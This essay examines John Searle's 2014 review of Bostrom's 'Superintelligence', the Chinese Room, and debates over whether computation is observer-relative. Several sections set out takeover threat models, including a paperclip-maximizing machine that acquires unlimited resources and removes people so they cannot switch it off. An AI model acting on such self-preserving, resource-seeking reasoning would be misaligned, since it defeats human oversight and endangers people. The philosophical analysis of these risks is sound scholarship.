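# John Searle's 2014 argument that computers cannot have goals, and the replies to it

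## The review, its author and the book it attacked

The New York Review of Books published "What Your Computer Can't Know", an essay by the American philosopher John Searle, in its issue of 9 October 2014. Searle was reviewing *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and *The 4th Revolution: How the Infosphere Is Reshaping Human Reality* by Luciano Floridi, also an Oxford philosopher. Oxford University Press published both books. Bostrom had argued that machines far more capable than people might one day destroy us. Searle replied that this danger was not real, because a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives and so cannot set out to destroy anyone. Several critics responded that a machine could do enormous damage without any of these.

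Two terms from the philosophy of mind, consciousness and intentionality, recur throughout the dispute. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as the feeling of a toothache. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defined intentionality as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs. A belief that it will rain, for example, is about the weather. Searle noted that a vague anxiety about nothing in particular lacks intentionality. The term is broader than "intending" to do something, since a person who is afraid of a spider has an intentional state without intending anything. A desire, in the full sense Searle had in mind, is a real mental state of this kind, and by 2014 he was arguing that nothing without consciousness could have one.

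### Searle and the Chinese Room

Searle joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in 1959, retired in 2014 and continued teaching there until 2016. He made his name with *Speech Acts* (1969), a study of what people do by speaking, such as promising and ordering. His later books include *Intentionality* (1983) and *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which is about things like money and marriage that exist only because people agree that they do. Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession, lists the National Humanities Medal and the Jean Nicod Prize among his honours in its death notice, *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025). It also reports that Berkeley stripped him of his emeritus status in 2019 after finding that he had violated its sexual harassment policies. He died on 17 September 2025, aged 93.

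Searle had been criticizing artificial intelligence for 34 years when he reviewed Bostrom. In his 1980 paper, he distinguished two views of computer programs. What he called weak AI is the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind, and he had no objection to it. What he called strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind and understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer "no", as a person would, although the story doesn't say. Supporters of strong AI took this to mean that the program understood the story.

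Searle's reply was a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand back when others come in, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, the sheets he returns answers, and the rules a program. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of the story. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that the computer does not understand the story either, and that following a program, however good, is not enough for understanding. People who make the systems reply, an objection Searle had met at Berkeley, accept that the man understands nothing.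 They argue that he is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise all of it and do the work in his head, even outdoors. The man now contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese. If someone then says that a Chinese subsystem inside the man understands, Searle replies that it can only match squiggles to other squiggles. The only reason to credit it with more, he says, is that it passes a test, and whether passing that test shows understanding is the very question in dispute.

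That last exchange has never satisfied Searle's opponents, and most of the large literature on the room consists of attempts to refute it. Searle infers that because the man does not understand Chinese, no part of him can, but a defender of the systems reply need not accept that inference.

The man's answers in the example are as good as a native speaker's because Searle stipulates that they are. His argument is about whether there is understanding behind the answers, and it doesn't limit how good a computer's answers can be. Searle counted the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allowed that some other machine might think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. He denied that running a program could by itself supply those powers. Semafor's *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) summed up the thought experiment as an argument that AI could never be conscious, which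 is a common summary but a stronger claim than the one he made.

### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* reached a wide public in 2014. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made similar arguments in an article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, and Elon Musk cited the book when he voiced his own worries. Bostrom uses the title word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An ordinary chess program beats any grandmaster but can do nothing else, whereas a superintelligence would have the same sort of lead over humans in chemistry, salesmanship, military planning and writing software.

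Bostrom's argument starts from what machines could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lays out the reasoning in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, its reply to Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The human brain is a physical system, so other physical systems should also be able to model their surroundings and choose actions by their likely results. Companies can make money from such systems even if nobody is interested in artificial minds. Once a program is good at computer science, it can do part of the work of designing better programs. Bostrom expected improvement to become very fast from that point on, a process called an intelligence explosion.

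Greater capability would be welcome if it came with good aims, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that it would. For his argument, a goal need only be an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably brings about in varied circumstances, whether or not the system experiences anything. A final goal is one that serves no further goal. Bostrom held that a system's intelligence puts hardly any limit on what its final goal could be, which he called the orthogonality thesis, so a brilliant machine could have aims quite unlike ours. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the book's chapter on ways for things to go wrong, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile. Such a machine may well work out that its makers meant something better than, say, paralysed facial muscles, but this would not change its goal, which is to produce smiles rather than to do what its makers meant.

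Bostrom argued that even a machine that only calculates the decimals of pi could be dangerous, because very different final goals give reason for the same intermediate steps. This claim is called instrumental convergence. More computers and more electricity would help a machine calculate more decimals of pi, and they would equally help a machine that counts grains of sand. Neither machine could continue its task if somebody switched it off. Bostrom concluded that "in many situations" a machine with such a goal would have reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove whatever threatened it, so the claim is about a strong tendency and allows exceptions.

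His favourite example is a machine that makes paperclips. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström retells it in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* In his version, the builders program the machine to make as many paperclips as it can. Once it becomes superintelligent, it understands that people will try to stop it from turning the Milky Way into a heap of paperclips, so it forms an instrumental desire to wipe them out.

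Searle would have objected to Häggström's use of "understands" and "desire" here, but the story works without either word. Suppose that the machine only compares courses of action by how many paperclips each would probably yield, and carries out the one with the highest number. A course on which people switch the machine off halfway yields few paperclips. A course on which people keep the iron ore and the power stations for their own use yields more, but still far fewer than one on which they don't. If the machine is capable enough to get rid of people easily, the course with the highest number has no people on it, and the machine carries it out. The calculation involves no hatred, and people matter to it only because they affect the number of paperclips.

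Russell made the same point more generally in a reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes. An optimizer is a system that selects actions or states to make some measure high. When it optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often set the remaining *n* − *k* variables, which the objective does not constrain, to extreme values. In the paperclip case, the objective includes the number of paperclips but not the number of living people. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the solution may be a disaster for them even though the system has done exactly what its objective specified.

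The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a comment that MIRI also quotes, accepted that intelligence and goals are independent but found this reassuring. Being smart is different from wanting something, he argued, so he saw no reason why clever robots would want to depose their masters. MIRI replies that Pinker is right about final goals but overlooks intermediate ones. Two final goals picked at random may have nothing in common, but the policies that serve them will tend to overlap, because matter, energy and continued operation are useful for nearly any goal. This seems a fair answer as far as it goes, since it shows why a machine's indifference to people would not protect them. How far a real machine would push such policies depends on what it can do and what exactly its goal is.

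### What Searle told his readers

Searle introduced *Superintelligence* as a warning of "the impending apocalypse", in which we will "soon" have computers as intelligent as ourselves, and then superintelligent ones that are likely to rise up and destroy us. This misstates Bostrom's view of the timing. In a 2013 survey of the most cited authors in AI, the median estimates were a 50 per cent chance by 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2070, of machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought these estimates put too little probability on later dates, and that a 10 per cent chance of such machines still not existing was too low even for 2100. He did expect superintelligent machines to follow quickly after human-level ones, whenever those arrived.

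The view that human-level machines would arrive soon fits Ray Kurzweil better. He is an inventor and futurist who expected them by about 2029, and Searle had reviewed his *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for the same magazine in 1999. The mistake hardly affects Searle's argument, which would rule out motives in computers at any date.

Searle took Bostrom to be warning of a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" and insisted that the malice would have to be real for the worry to be real. The paperclip example involves no malice, and Bostrom's book has a note, which Searle did not mention, setting aside the question of whether a machine could have true intentionality. But Searle's complaint extends beyond malice to the terms in which Bostrom makes his whole case. Computers, Searle wrote, have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". If that is so,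 anyone who speaks of a machine's goals or its reasons for acting needs to explain what those words mean.

Readers disagreed about the review from the start. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered it on 20 September, before its cover date, in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). He thought Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour and whether it is conscious is irrelevant. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) found Searle's review persuasive, and so did a reader who wrote to The New York Review of Books to commend it as an example of conceptual clarification. Floridi sent the magazine an angry letter about the review's treatment of his book, and Searle replied in print.

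Hibbard and Häggström could accept much of what Searle says about what goes on inside a computer and still reject his conclusion, so the Chinese Room argument cannot settle the matter alone, even if it is correct. Their disagreement with him is about whether people are safe from a machine that wants nothing.

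## Searle's argument, premise by premise

Searle never numbered the steps of his argument. Put in order, it has four premises and two conclusions:

- P1: What a machine does is computation only relative to someone who interprets it so.
- P2: Beliefs and desires are observer-independent, meaning that they exist whatever anyone else thinks, and they need consciousness.
- P3: Running a program does not produce consciousness.
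- First conclusion: Computers have no desires.
- P4: A machine endangers us of its own accord only if its motives are real.
- Second conclusion: Superintelligent computers destroying us "all by themselves" are no real danger.

Searle can reach the first conclusion from P2 together with either P1 or P3. That conclusion is only about what goes on inside computers, and P4 is the only premise that connects it to anyone's safety.

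### Two senses of "subjective"

Searle distinguishes observer-independent things, such as mountains and molecules, which exist regardless of what anybody thinks, from observer-relative things, such as money and marriage, which exist only by agreement. A dollar bill has features of both kinds. Its paper has the same chemical properties whatever people believe, but it is a dollar only because people treat it as one.

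Searle distinguishes desires from money, though both depend on minds, by separating two senses of "subjective" and "objective". He explains them in *The Construction of Social Reality*, and New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes the explanation alongside long extracts from the review. The epistemic sense applies to judgments. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is an objective judgment because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. The ontological sense applies to how things exist. A pain is subjective in this sense because it exists only if somebody feels it, while a mountain is objective because it can exist without anyone.

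Something can be subjective in one sense and objective in the other. A man's lower back pain is ontologically subjective, but it is an epistemically objective fact that he has it, whatever anyone else thinks. Searle thinks of desires in the same way. A castaway who wants water wants it even if nobody else ever finds out, so the desire is observer-independent although it exists only in the castaway's mind. On this view, whether a machine wants anything has a true answer that doesn't depend on how we prefer to talk.

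There are objective facts about observer-relative things too. A software engineer's reply to the review, Toilet Philosopher's *What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014), quotes one of Searle's examples, the existence of The New York Review of Books itself. So P1 doesn't make a machine's computation a matter of opinion. Anyone can check that a calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 is faulty. But Searle argues that, apart from the way people read the display, there is no addition for the calculator to get wrong.

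### The calculator and the chess computer

Searle introduces P1 by noting that the word "computer" originally meant a person who computes. When he adds 2 + 2 and gets 4, he is a computer in this old sense, and his computation is "observer independent, intrinsic, original, and real". When a pocket calculator gives the same answer, the changes in its circuits are also observer-independent, but they count as addition only because people take some states of the circuit to stand for 2 and others for 4. Without such an interpretation, Searle says, the changes are "just electrical sequences".

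Searle adds that the interpreter may be "actual or possible". A calculator running in an empty house therefore still computes in the observer-relative sense, since somebody could come in and read it. But it has no thoughts about numbers or, in his words, no "psychological reality".

His larger example is chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and two years later, in his review of Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, Searle explained why he thought only Kasparov had literally played. Kasparov was looking at a board, trying to work out his next move, planning his strategy and no doubt thinking about earlier matches. Deep Blue was scanning 200 million positions a second. It followed the possible moves and countermoves to about twelve levels, and in some positions as far as forty moves ahead. It then gave each final position a number, using a scoring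 function that, according to IBM, took in about 8,000 factors. The number was low if Deep Blue had lost its queen, for example, and high if it had taken its opponent's. It used these numbers to score the earlier positions and chose the move that led to the highest number.

Searle argued that when Deep Blue played chess against Kasparov, nothing Kasparov was doing happened inside the machine. Its symbols stood for chess pieces because the programmers used them that way, and the same symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He concluded that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers.

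Searle accepted that this account doesn't make Deep Blue a weaker opponent. He was happy to say that the machine had more intelligence at chess than Kasparov in an observer-relative sense, because it got better results. He denied it intelligence only in the psychological sense, the one in which he was more intelligent than his dog. He thought "simulated cognition" would have been a better name for the field than "artificial intelligence". The procedure he describes is much the same as the paperclip machine's, and Searle and Bostrom could agree on every step and still disagree about whether the machine has a goal.

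### Why desires need consciousness

P2 claims that desires are observer-independent and that they need consciousness. The route through P1 uses the first claim, and the route through P3 uses the second. In the review, Searle writes of a superintelligence's malicious motivation, "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He treated thinking the same way. When Almond (2009) asked him in the interview *John Searle* whether a computer can think, he replied that it depends on what one means by "computer" and "think", and he took thinking to mean conscious thought.

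The most sensible reading of P2 is that only a being capable of consciousness can have desires. Searle can't have meant that a desire must be conscious at every moment. A student who wants to become a doctor still wants it while asleep, and Searle himself supposed that Kasparov had "all sorts of unconscious thoughts" during the match. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he rejected the idea of unconsciously following rules that are "inaccessible in principle to consciousness". This reading also fits the review, in which Searle asks why it is so important that "the system be capable of consciousness".

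Searle gives P2 rather thin support, though both routes need it. In Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who had returned to the full review reports that Searle compares a spell-checking program on a laptop with human cognition, and concludes from the difference that it would never make sense to attribute psychological states to any computational system. The reader didn't find this convincing, and it is hard to see why anyone should. A spell-checker plainly wants nothing, but it also does very little that would tempt people to say it wants something, so it is a poor guide to machines that make plans and change them when something gets in the way.

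### The artificial heart

P3 comes from the Chinese Room, but it needs an extra step because the man in the room is conscious and just doesn't understand Chinese. To reach a conclusion about consciousness, Searle relies on what a program is. A program specifies which symbols to produce in response to which others, and many different physical devices can run it. Brains cause consciousness by particular biological processes, and a purely formal specification doesn't guarantee that a device running the program has the same power to cause consciousness. Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that he repeated the point in a talk at Google, saying that computation "by itself is never going to be sufficient for thinking".

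Searle often explains this as the difference between simulating a thing and duplicating it. In his review of Kurzweil, he wrote that nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza. He also said that he could easily program his computer to print "I am conscious", but that this would be no evidence that it was conscious.

In the 2014 review, Searle uses the heart as an analogy. Computer models helped engineers build artificial hearts, but a model of a heart doesn't move blood. An artificial heart does, because it is a physical pump like the real one, even though it contains no muscle tissue. Searle argues that an artificial brain would likewise have to "literally create consciousness" and not just model the processes that create it.

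Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review, objects that even an artificial heart duplicates a heart only in part. He asks whether it can skip a beat in a moment of terror or grow stronger with exercise. These differences hardly matter for a heart, since a patient needs it to pump and pumping is well understood. The brain is harder because nobody knows which of its workings produce consciousness. Searle admits in his review that we can't yet tell how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential. The heart example makes his distinction clear, but we can't use it to determine whether a computer that copied a brain's organization in great detail would leave out anything that mattered.

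In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine, a sympathetic reader, points out that Searle also doesn't directly address the view that consciousness arises once information processing becomes complex enough. Levine thinks supporters of this view need to argue for it. He says that a mouse is capable of fear and desire and his MacBook Air isn't, which suggests that consciousness is something other than advanced processing. The challenge is reasonable, but it assumes that the laptop isn't conscious, which a determined opponent might ask him to prove.

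### Two routes and a gap

Searle's argument using P1 is that a machine's computation exists only relative to an interpreter, while a desire exists whatever any interpreter thinks, so a desire can't consist in a machine's computation. He had already argued this way in an exchange over his review of Christof Koch's book on consciousness. According to the theory at issue, a photodiode, a simple light sensor, has exactly one bit of consciousness because it contains information. Searle answered that the information exists only relative to a conscious observer who knows what the photodiode does, so it couldn't be what made the photodiode conscious.

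The argument that uses P3 doesn't depend on observers. Even if a machine really does run its program, whether or not anybody could interpret it, running a program doesn't produce consciousness. Desires need consciousness, so the program gives the machine no desires.

New Savanna quotes the passage on the artificial heart and asks what biochemistry has to do with the earlier point about calculators. The two have very little to do with each other, because the calculator belongs to P1 and the heart to P3. There is also a slight tension between these premises. The Chinese Room, which supports P3, assumes that a computer manipulates symbols, but Searle came to think that nothing is a symbol except relative to some observer or user, which is the idea behind P1. Preston quotes his remark that "syntax is essentially an observer-relative notion", which Searle regarded as the deeper problem for the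 computer theory of mind. The premises don't contradict each other, since Searle can say that a program wouldn't produce consciousness even if the machine ran it in the fullest sense. A critic who refutes only P1 or only P3 still has to answer the argument from the other premise, whereas refuting P2 would defeat both arguments.

Both routes also stop slightly short of the first conclusion, because they show at most that a computer's program gives it no desires. Its circuits are as observer-independent as a brain, and something about them other than the program might produce consciousness. Searle saw this, and wrote in 1999 that he couldn't prove that a computer isn't conscious, any more than he could prove it of his chair. He still considered the idea out of the question "for purely neurobiological reasons". But in a letter about a review of Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, he denied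 ever having held that a computer couldn't be conscious because it was made of transistors.

So the claim that "computers have no desires" rests partly on an empirical judgment that ordinary electronics lacks the powers that brains have. Many people would accept that judgment about a laptop, but it doesn't follow from P1 and P3.

### From desires to safety

Häggström is willing to grant for the sake of argument that computers have no real desires. He picks out one passage as the core of Searle's review. In it Searle says that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, since it doesn't matter whether an autopilot or a chess program is conscious so long as it does the job. But when the worry is malice, Searle writes, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real".

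Few people would dispute that last remark, since there is no reason to fear malice from a machine that can't be malicious. But it doesn't follow that the machine is harmless, and Searle needs the stronger claim in P4 to reach that conclusion. He doesn't state P4 explicitly, but he relies on it when he says that the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us is "not a real danger" because the machinery has no beliefs, desires or motivations. Levine makes the premise explicit in his paraphrase, writing that we have as little reason to expect a revolt from even the finest computer as from a table or a chair, because computers won't want anything. But a chair also does nothing, so the comparison doesn't show whether we are safe from it because it wants nothing or because it does nothing.

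Searle's own example of a dangerous machine shows that P4 is narrower than it first appears. "It is easy to imagine", he writes, robots that a conscious mind has programmed "to kill every recognizable human in sight". These robots would have no more desires than a pocket calculator, so he accepts that a machine can kill people without wanting to. But he calls the idea of computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us" unrealistic. P4 is therefore about where a danger starts, not how much damage a machine could do. The killer robots act on a person's murderous motive, whereas the uprising Searle dismisses would require the computer to have that motive itself. The paperclip machine fits neither description, since neither the machine nor the people who built it wanted anyone dead.

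Searle was writing about the project of building an artificial brain when he said that "what matters are the inner mental processes, not the external behavior", although the remark sounds like a defence of P4. It makes good sense in that context, because someone trying to create a mind has to get the processes right, not just produce a convincing imitation. Hibbard was answering this remark when he said that Searle had things backwards, but his reply does apply to P4, where Searle makes our safety depend on whether a motive is real.

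Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain, and he thought people might build one from quite different materials, as they had built artificial hearts. He knew of nobody in artificial intelligence who had taken the project seriously. A successful artificial brain would be conscious and could have desires in the full sense, including a desire to harm people. P1 and P3 would give no reason to doubt that its motives were real, nor would P4 give any reason to think it safe. Searle could reassure people only that nobody knows how to build such a machine. In 1999 he called the period "the age of neurobiological infancy".

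## Whether computation exists only relative to an observer

Searle's 2014 argument against Bostrom uses P1, the premise that a machine computes only relative to someone who interprets it as computing. He first argued for P1 in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990), his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. He was arguing against cognitivism, the view that the brain is a digital computer, which he distinguished from both strong and weak AI. He argued that no fact about a brain could make it a computer.

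### The wall and the word processor

Searle started from Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine can change a 0 on its tape to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and move the tape one square left or right. Each instruction in its program gives an action and the condition for carrying it out. A home computer contains things that people can treat as 0s and 1s, but no actual 0s and 1s and no tape. Almost anything can be treated this way. Searle quotes colleagues who delighted in inventing examples. Ned Block described logic gates that work by cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn imagined pigeons working as a Turing machine by pecking.

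Supporters of cognitivism saw nothing odd in computers being made of different materials, since a carburettor can be brass or steel. Searle thought the comparison failed because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which is why, he said, nobody proposes to build one out of pigeons. A computer only has to have states to which we can assign 0s and 1s.

He drew two conclusions from this, one much easier to refute than the other. The famous one is that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the day, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. If so, calling the brain a computer tells us nothing about it, since the stomach and the state of Kansas would be computers too.

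Searle also concludes that syntax, the arrangement of symbols that a program works on, isn't a physical property. A voltage is a symbol only if somebody uses it as one, unlike mass, which an object has whatever anyone does with it. Searle compares this with chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but we couldn't discover that they were functioning as chairs unless somebody sat in them or regarded them as seats. Similarly, he allows that we might find a pattern in a brain that matched the text editor vi step for step, but saying that the brain was computing would add an interpretation to the pattern.

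Searle himself thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that required the right causal relations among a program's states, would probably exclude the wall, and he mentioned unpublished work by three researchers along these lines. But he said this would not help cognitivism, because the point about syntax would still hold.

### One gate, two readings

For example, an electronic gate might have two input wires and one output wire, whose voltage is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually read a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, but they could do the reverse.

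| Input A | Input B | Output | High read as 1 | High read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means 1. If high means 0, the same gate computes OR, since its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the silicon makes one reading more correct than the other. The same applies to larger circuits. A circuit that adds *x* and *y* on the usual reading computes *x* + *y* + 1 if we swap the meanings of high and low on every wire, so 2 and 2 make 5.

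The philosopher John Preston thinks Searle was right that computation depends on people, but argues in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that "observer" is the wrong word, because looking at a device doesn't affect what it computes. What it computes depends on how its designers assigned 0 and 1 to its voltages, and they could equally well have assigned them the other way round. He compares this with currency. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on what a central bank did in the past, so the question has an objective answer, but the answer isn't a fact of chemistry. On Preston's version, computers literally compute, whatever anybody now thinks.

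The gate allows far fewer readings than the wall was supposed to. In a 2002 essay that Preston quotes, Searle denied that observer-dependent meant arbitrary, and said that "you cannot use just any piece of circuitry as an and-gate". No relabelling makes this gate an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. An exclusive-or gate gives each output in two of the four rows of its table, but this gate's output is high in only one row. The AND and OR readings are also closely related, since swapping 1 and 0 throughout turns one into the other. So the physics limits the possible readings to a small family, and we choose among them.

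### Chalmers and the rock

The best-known reply to Searle's wall example is by David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) mainly addresses Hilary Putnam's detailed 1988 proof of a similar claim. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving from one to the next. Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every such automaton that takes no input.

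His construction relies on the rock never being in exactly the same total state twice, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. He divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into one-minute intervals and labels the rock's states during them s₁ to s₇. He then takes an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He defines *a* as the condition of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and *b* as the condition of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then passes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the automaton passes through A and B. We could define the conditions differently to match any other automaton of this kind.

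Chalmers objects that this matches only what actually happened, while an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If a lorry had shaken the ground at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is on neither list. The rules may also cover states that never came up between 12:00 and 12:07, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. When a writer using WordStar types *p*, a *p* appears, and if she had typed *q*, a *q* would have appeared. A wall whose molecules happened to match one session of typing would have done nothing different if she had hit another key.

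Chalmers then improves Putnam's argument. He proves that an object implements every automaton without inputs, including the unused rules, if it contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever anyone sets it. He accepts this result and concludes that such automata are far too simple to describe a mind. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but an object that also records every input it receives will implement any automaton with the same outward behaviour. For example, a device that prints 0 whatever number it is given would, with a dial and a recorder attached, count as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this type.

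Chalmers describes a machine's state as a list of parts, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], with rules for how each part depends on the previous state and inputs. He calls this a combinatorial-state automaton. A physical system implements it only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system, and the regions would affect one another as the rules require for every combination of states and inputs. A wall has almost no chance of meeting that condition for WordStar. Some absurd systems, in which every region stores a complete record of all the others, still meet it, but they would have to grow impossibly fast. With three parts, such a system would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps. Chalmers thought a better definition would exclude even these and left it for others to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build on his account, replacing its rather loose idea of mirroring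 with causal abstraction, an exact relation between a detailed causal model of a system and a simpler one.

This answers the example of the wall, but not that of the gate. The gate would give the correct output for all four rows of the truth table, even for inputs it never receives, whether we read it as AND or as OR. Chalmers can accept that, since he grants that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense. Most systems implement several automata, and we choose which to talk about. Whether a system implements a given automaton is still a matter of fact, and the gate implements both AND and OR.

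Some philosophers doubt that unused possibilities should matter so much. In *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited period any open physical system at least goes through the same steps as a given program running on a given input, and that this is enough to show that conscious experience can't be a matter of functional organization. Chalmers himself mentions a related worry of Tim Maudlin's. It is hard to believe that blocking a connection a system wasn't going to use anyway could alone end its consciousness. These are serious problems for anyone who thinks, contrary to P3, that running a program produces experience. They give us no reason to think that a wall runs WordStar, because a word processor must also be able to respond to keys that weren't pressed, had they been pressed.

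### What Searle can answer

Searle had replied to this kind of argument before Chalmers made it. He could agree that a computer has a causal pattern that the wall lacks, because he never denied that such patterns exist in nature. But he held that a pattern is not computation until somebody gives its states a computational role. He also held that 0s and 1s have no causal powers of their own. People say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the computer was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. According to Searle, such explanations rely on the physics of the circuit and the programmer's intentions, and there is no separate level at which the program itself does anything.

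In giving this answer, Searle concedes what his opponents need. Someone who believes that a machine could have desires can say that a desire consists in the right causal organization, with parts that would affect one another in the right ways, and not in symbols. Searle has just agreed that such organization exists whether or not anyone interprets it, so P1 doesn't rule out this view. To reject it, he has to argue that the organization wouldn't be conscious, and then he is relying on P2 and P3. Chalmers doesn't claim to have shown that minds arise from causal organization, and he calls his account of implementation the easy half of the story.

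Gualtiero Piccinini tries to do without the interpreter in another way. On his mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process digits according to a rule. A digit is a kind of physical state, such as a range of voltages, that the mechanism distinguishes from other kinds, and it need not stand for anything. A wall doesn't compute, because no part of it has the function of distinguishing one pattern of molecules from another. A mechanist can describe the work of the gate in the table completely, without mentioning AND or OR, by saying that it works with two kinds of digit and outputs the high kind only when it receives two high digits.

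Searle would reply that functions are observer-relative too, and this claim matters even more for goals. Piccinini also holds that the rules a computer follows don't depend on any particular physical medium, and *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* attacks the mechanistic account on this point. Still, the gate clearly responded differently to high and low voltages before anybody labelled them.

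In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), Ronald Endicott argues against P1 by pointing out that it conflicts with Searle's own earlier work. The Chinese Room argument treats a computer's symbols as real, he notes, whereas under P1 they exist only relative to an observer. Searle had already admitted this in 1990, saying that he had made a mistake in taking the computer's syntax for granted and "should have seen it ten years ago".

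The withdrawal damages the Chinese Room argument less than Endicott's charge implies. By the standards of the 1990 address, the man in the room really computes, because he consciously follows the rules and they help cause what he does. He therefore does more than an electronic computer, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle can no longer say that the man and the machine are doing the same thing, but he can say that if the man's rule-following isn't enough for understanding, the machine's imitation of it isn't either.

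Endicott's better objection is that Searle uses "intrinsic" in three different senses. Sometimes he means that the physical facts settle what the symbols are, sometimes that symbols can be defined in physical terms, and most often that symbols are real. Even if nobody can define "symbol" in the vocabulary of physics, symbols could still exist without observers. Preston similarly objects that if syntax is a matter of shape, it seems as physical as anything could be, since birds flew in V-formations long before there were people to see them or an alphabet with a V in it.

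In *Models, maps and metaphors*, Yasemin Erden defends Searle by extending his claim. Erden argues from Kant that we can know even a line only as something an observer has drawn and recognized, so we should not be surprised that computation needs an observer too. But Searle wanted to contrast computation with processes like photosynthesis, which green leaves carry out whatever anyone thinks, and that contrast disappears if lines and leaves need observers too.

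### Floridi's third category

Floridi made the most basic objection in an angry letter, which The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's answer. He accused Searle of assuming that everything must be either relative to an observer or absolute, when many things are relational. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it. Grass is food for a cow but not for us, and sand is food for neither. Floridi thought information works the same way, since a train timetable informs only if there is the right kind of message and receiver. He wrote that insisting information must be relative or absolute was like insisting that the border between two countries must lie in one of them.

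In his printed answer, Searle hardly addresses this point and does not mention food. He repeats that information exists either in conscious thought or in a derivative form, as in books, computers and temperature gauges, and that both depend on conscious minds. He spends most of his reply on Floridi's larger claims, such as that "what is real is informational", and on whether Turing deserved credit for them.

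Grass as food for a cow is a good example because the cow doesn't have to interpret the grass as food or have any opinion about it. A property can depend on a relation between two things without depending on an observer. Inside a computer, the output of one gate is the input of the next, and whether a voltage is high enough depends on what the next gate responds to. Searle could say that this relation is merely electrical and doesn't make the voltage a symbol. Floridi would need to show why it does make the voltage a symbol, and his letter is too short for that.

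Whichever of them is right, Searle and Floridi agree that computers understand nothing. Floridi says that digital systems cannot think or know, and that the machines which outdo us at more and more tasks are "no cleverer than a toaster". He thinks the pressing question is what our surroundings increasingly allow such machines to achieve. A person can therefore reject Searle's division of the world in two, agree with him about machine minds, and still think that he is worrying about the wrong thing.

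### The mapmaker

P1 was revived in 2026, mainly by Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that AI can simulate consciousness but never have it. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reported 28,304 downloads in the first six weeks, and notes that Lerchner doesn't speak for his employer.

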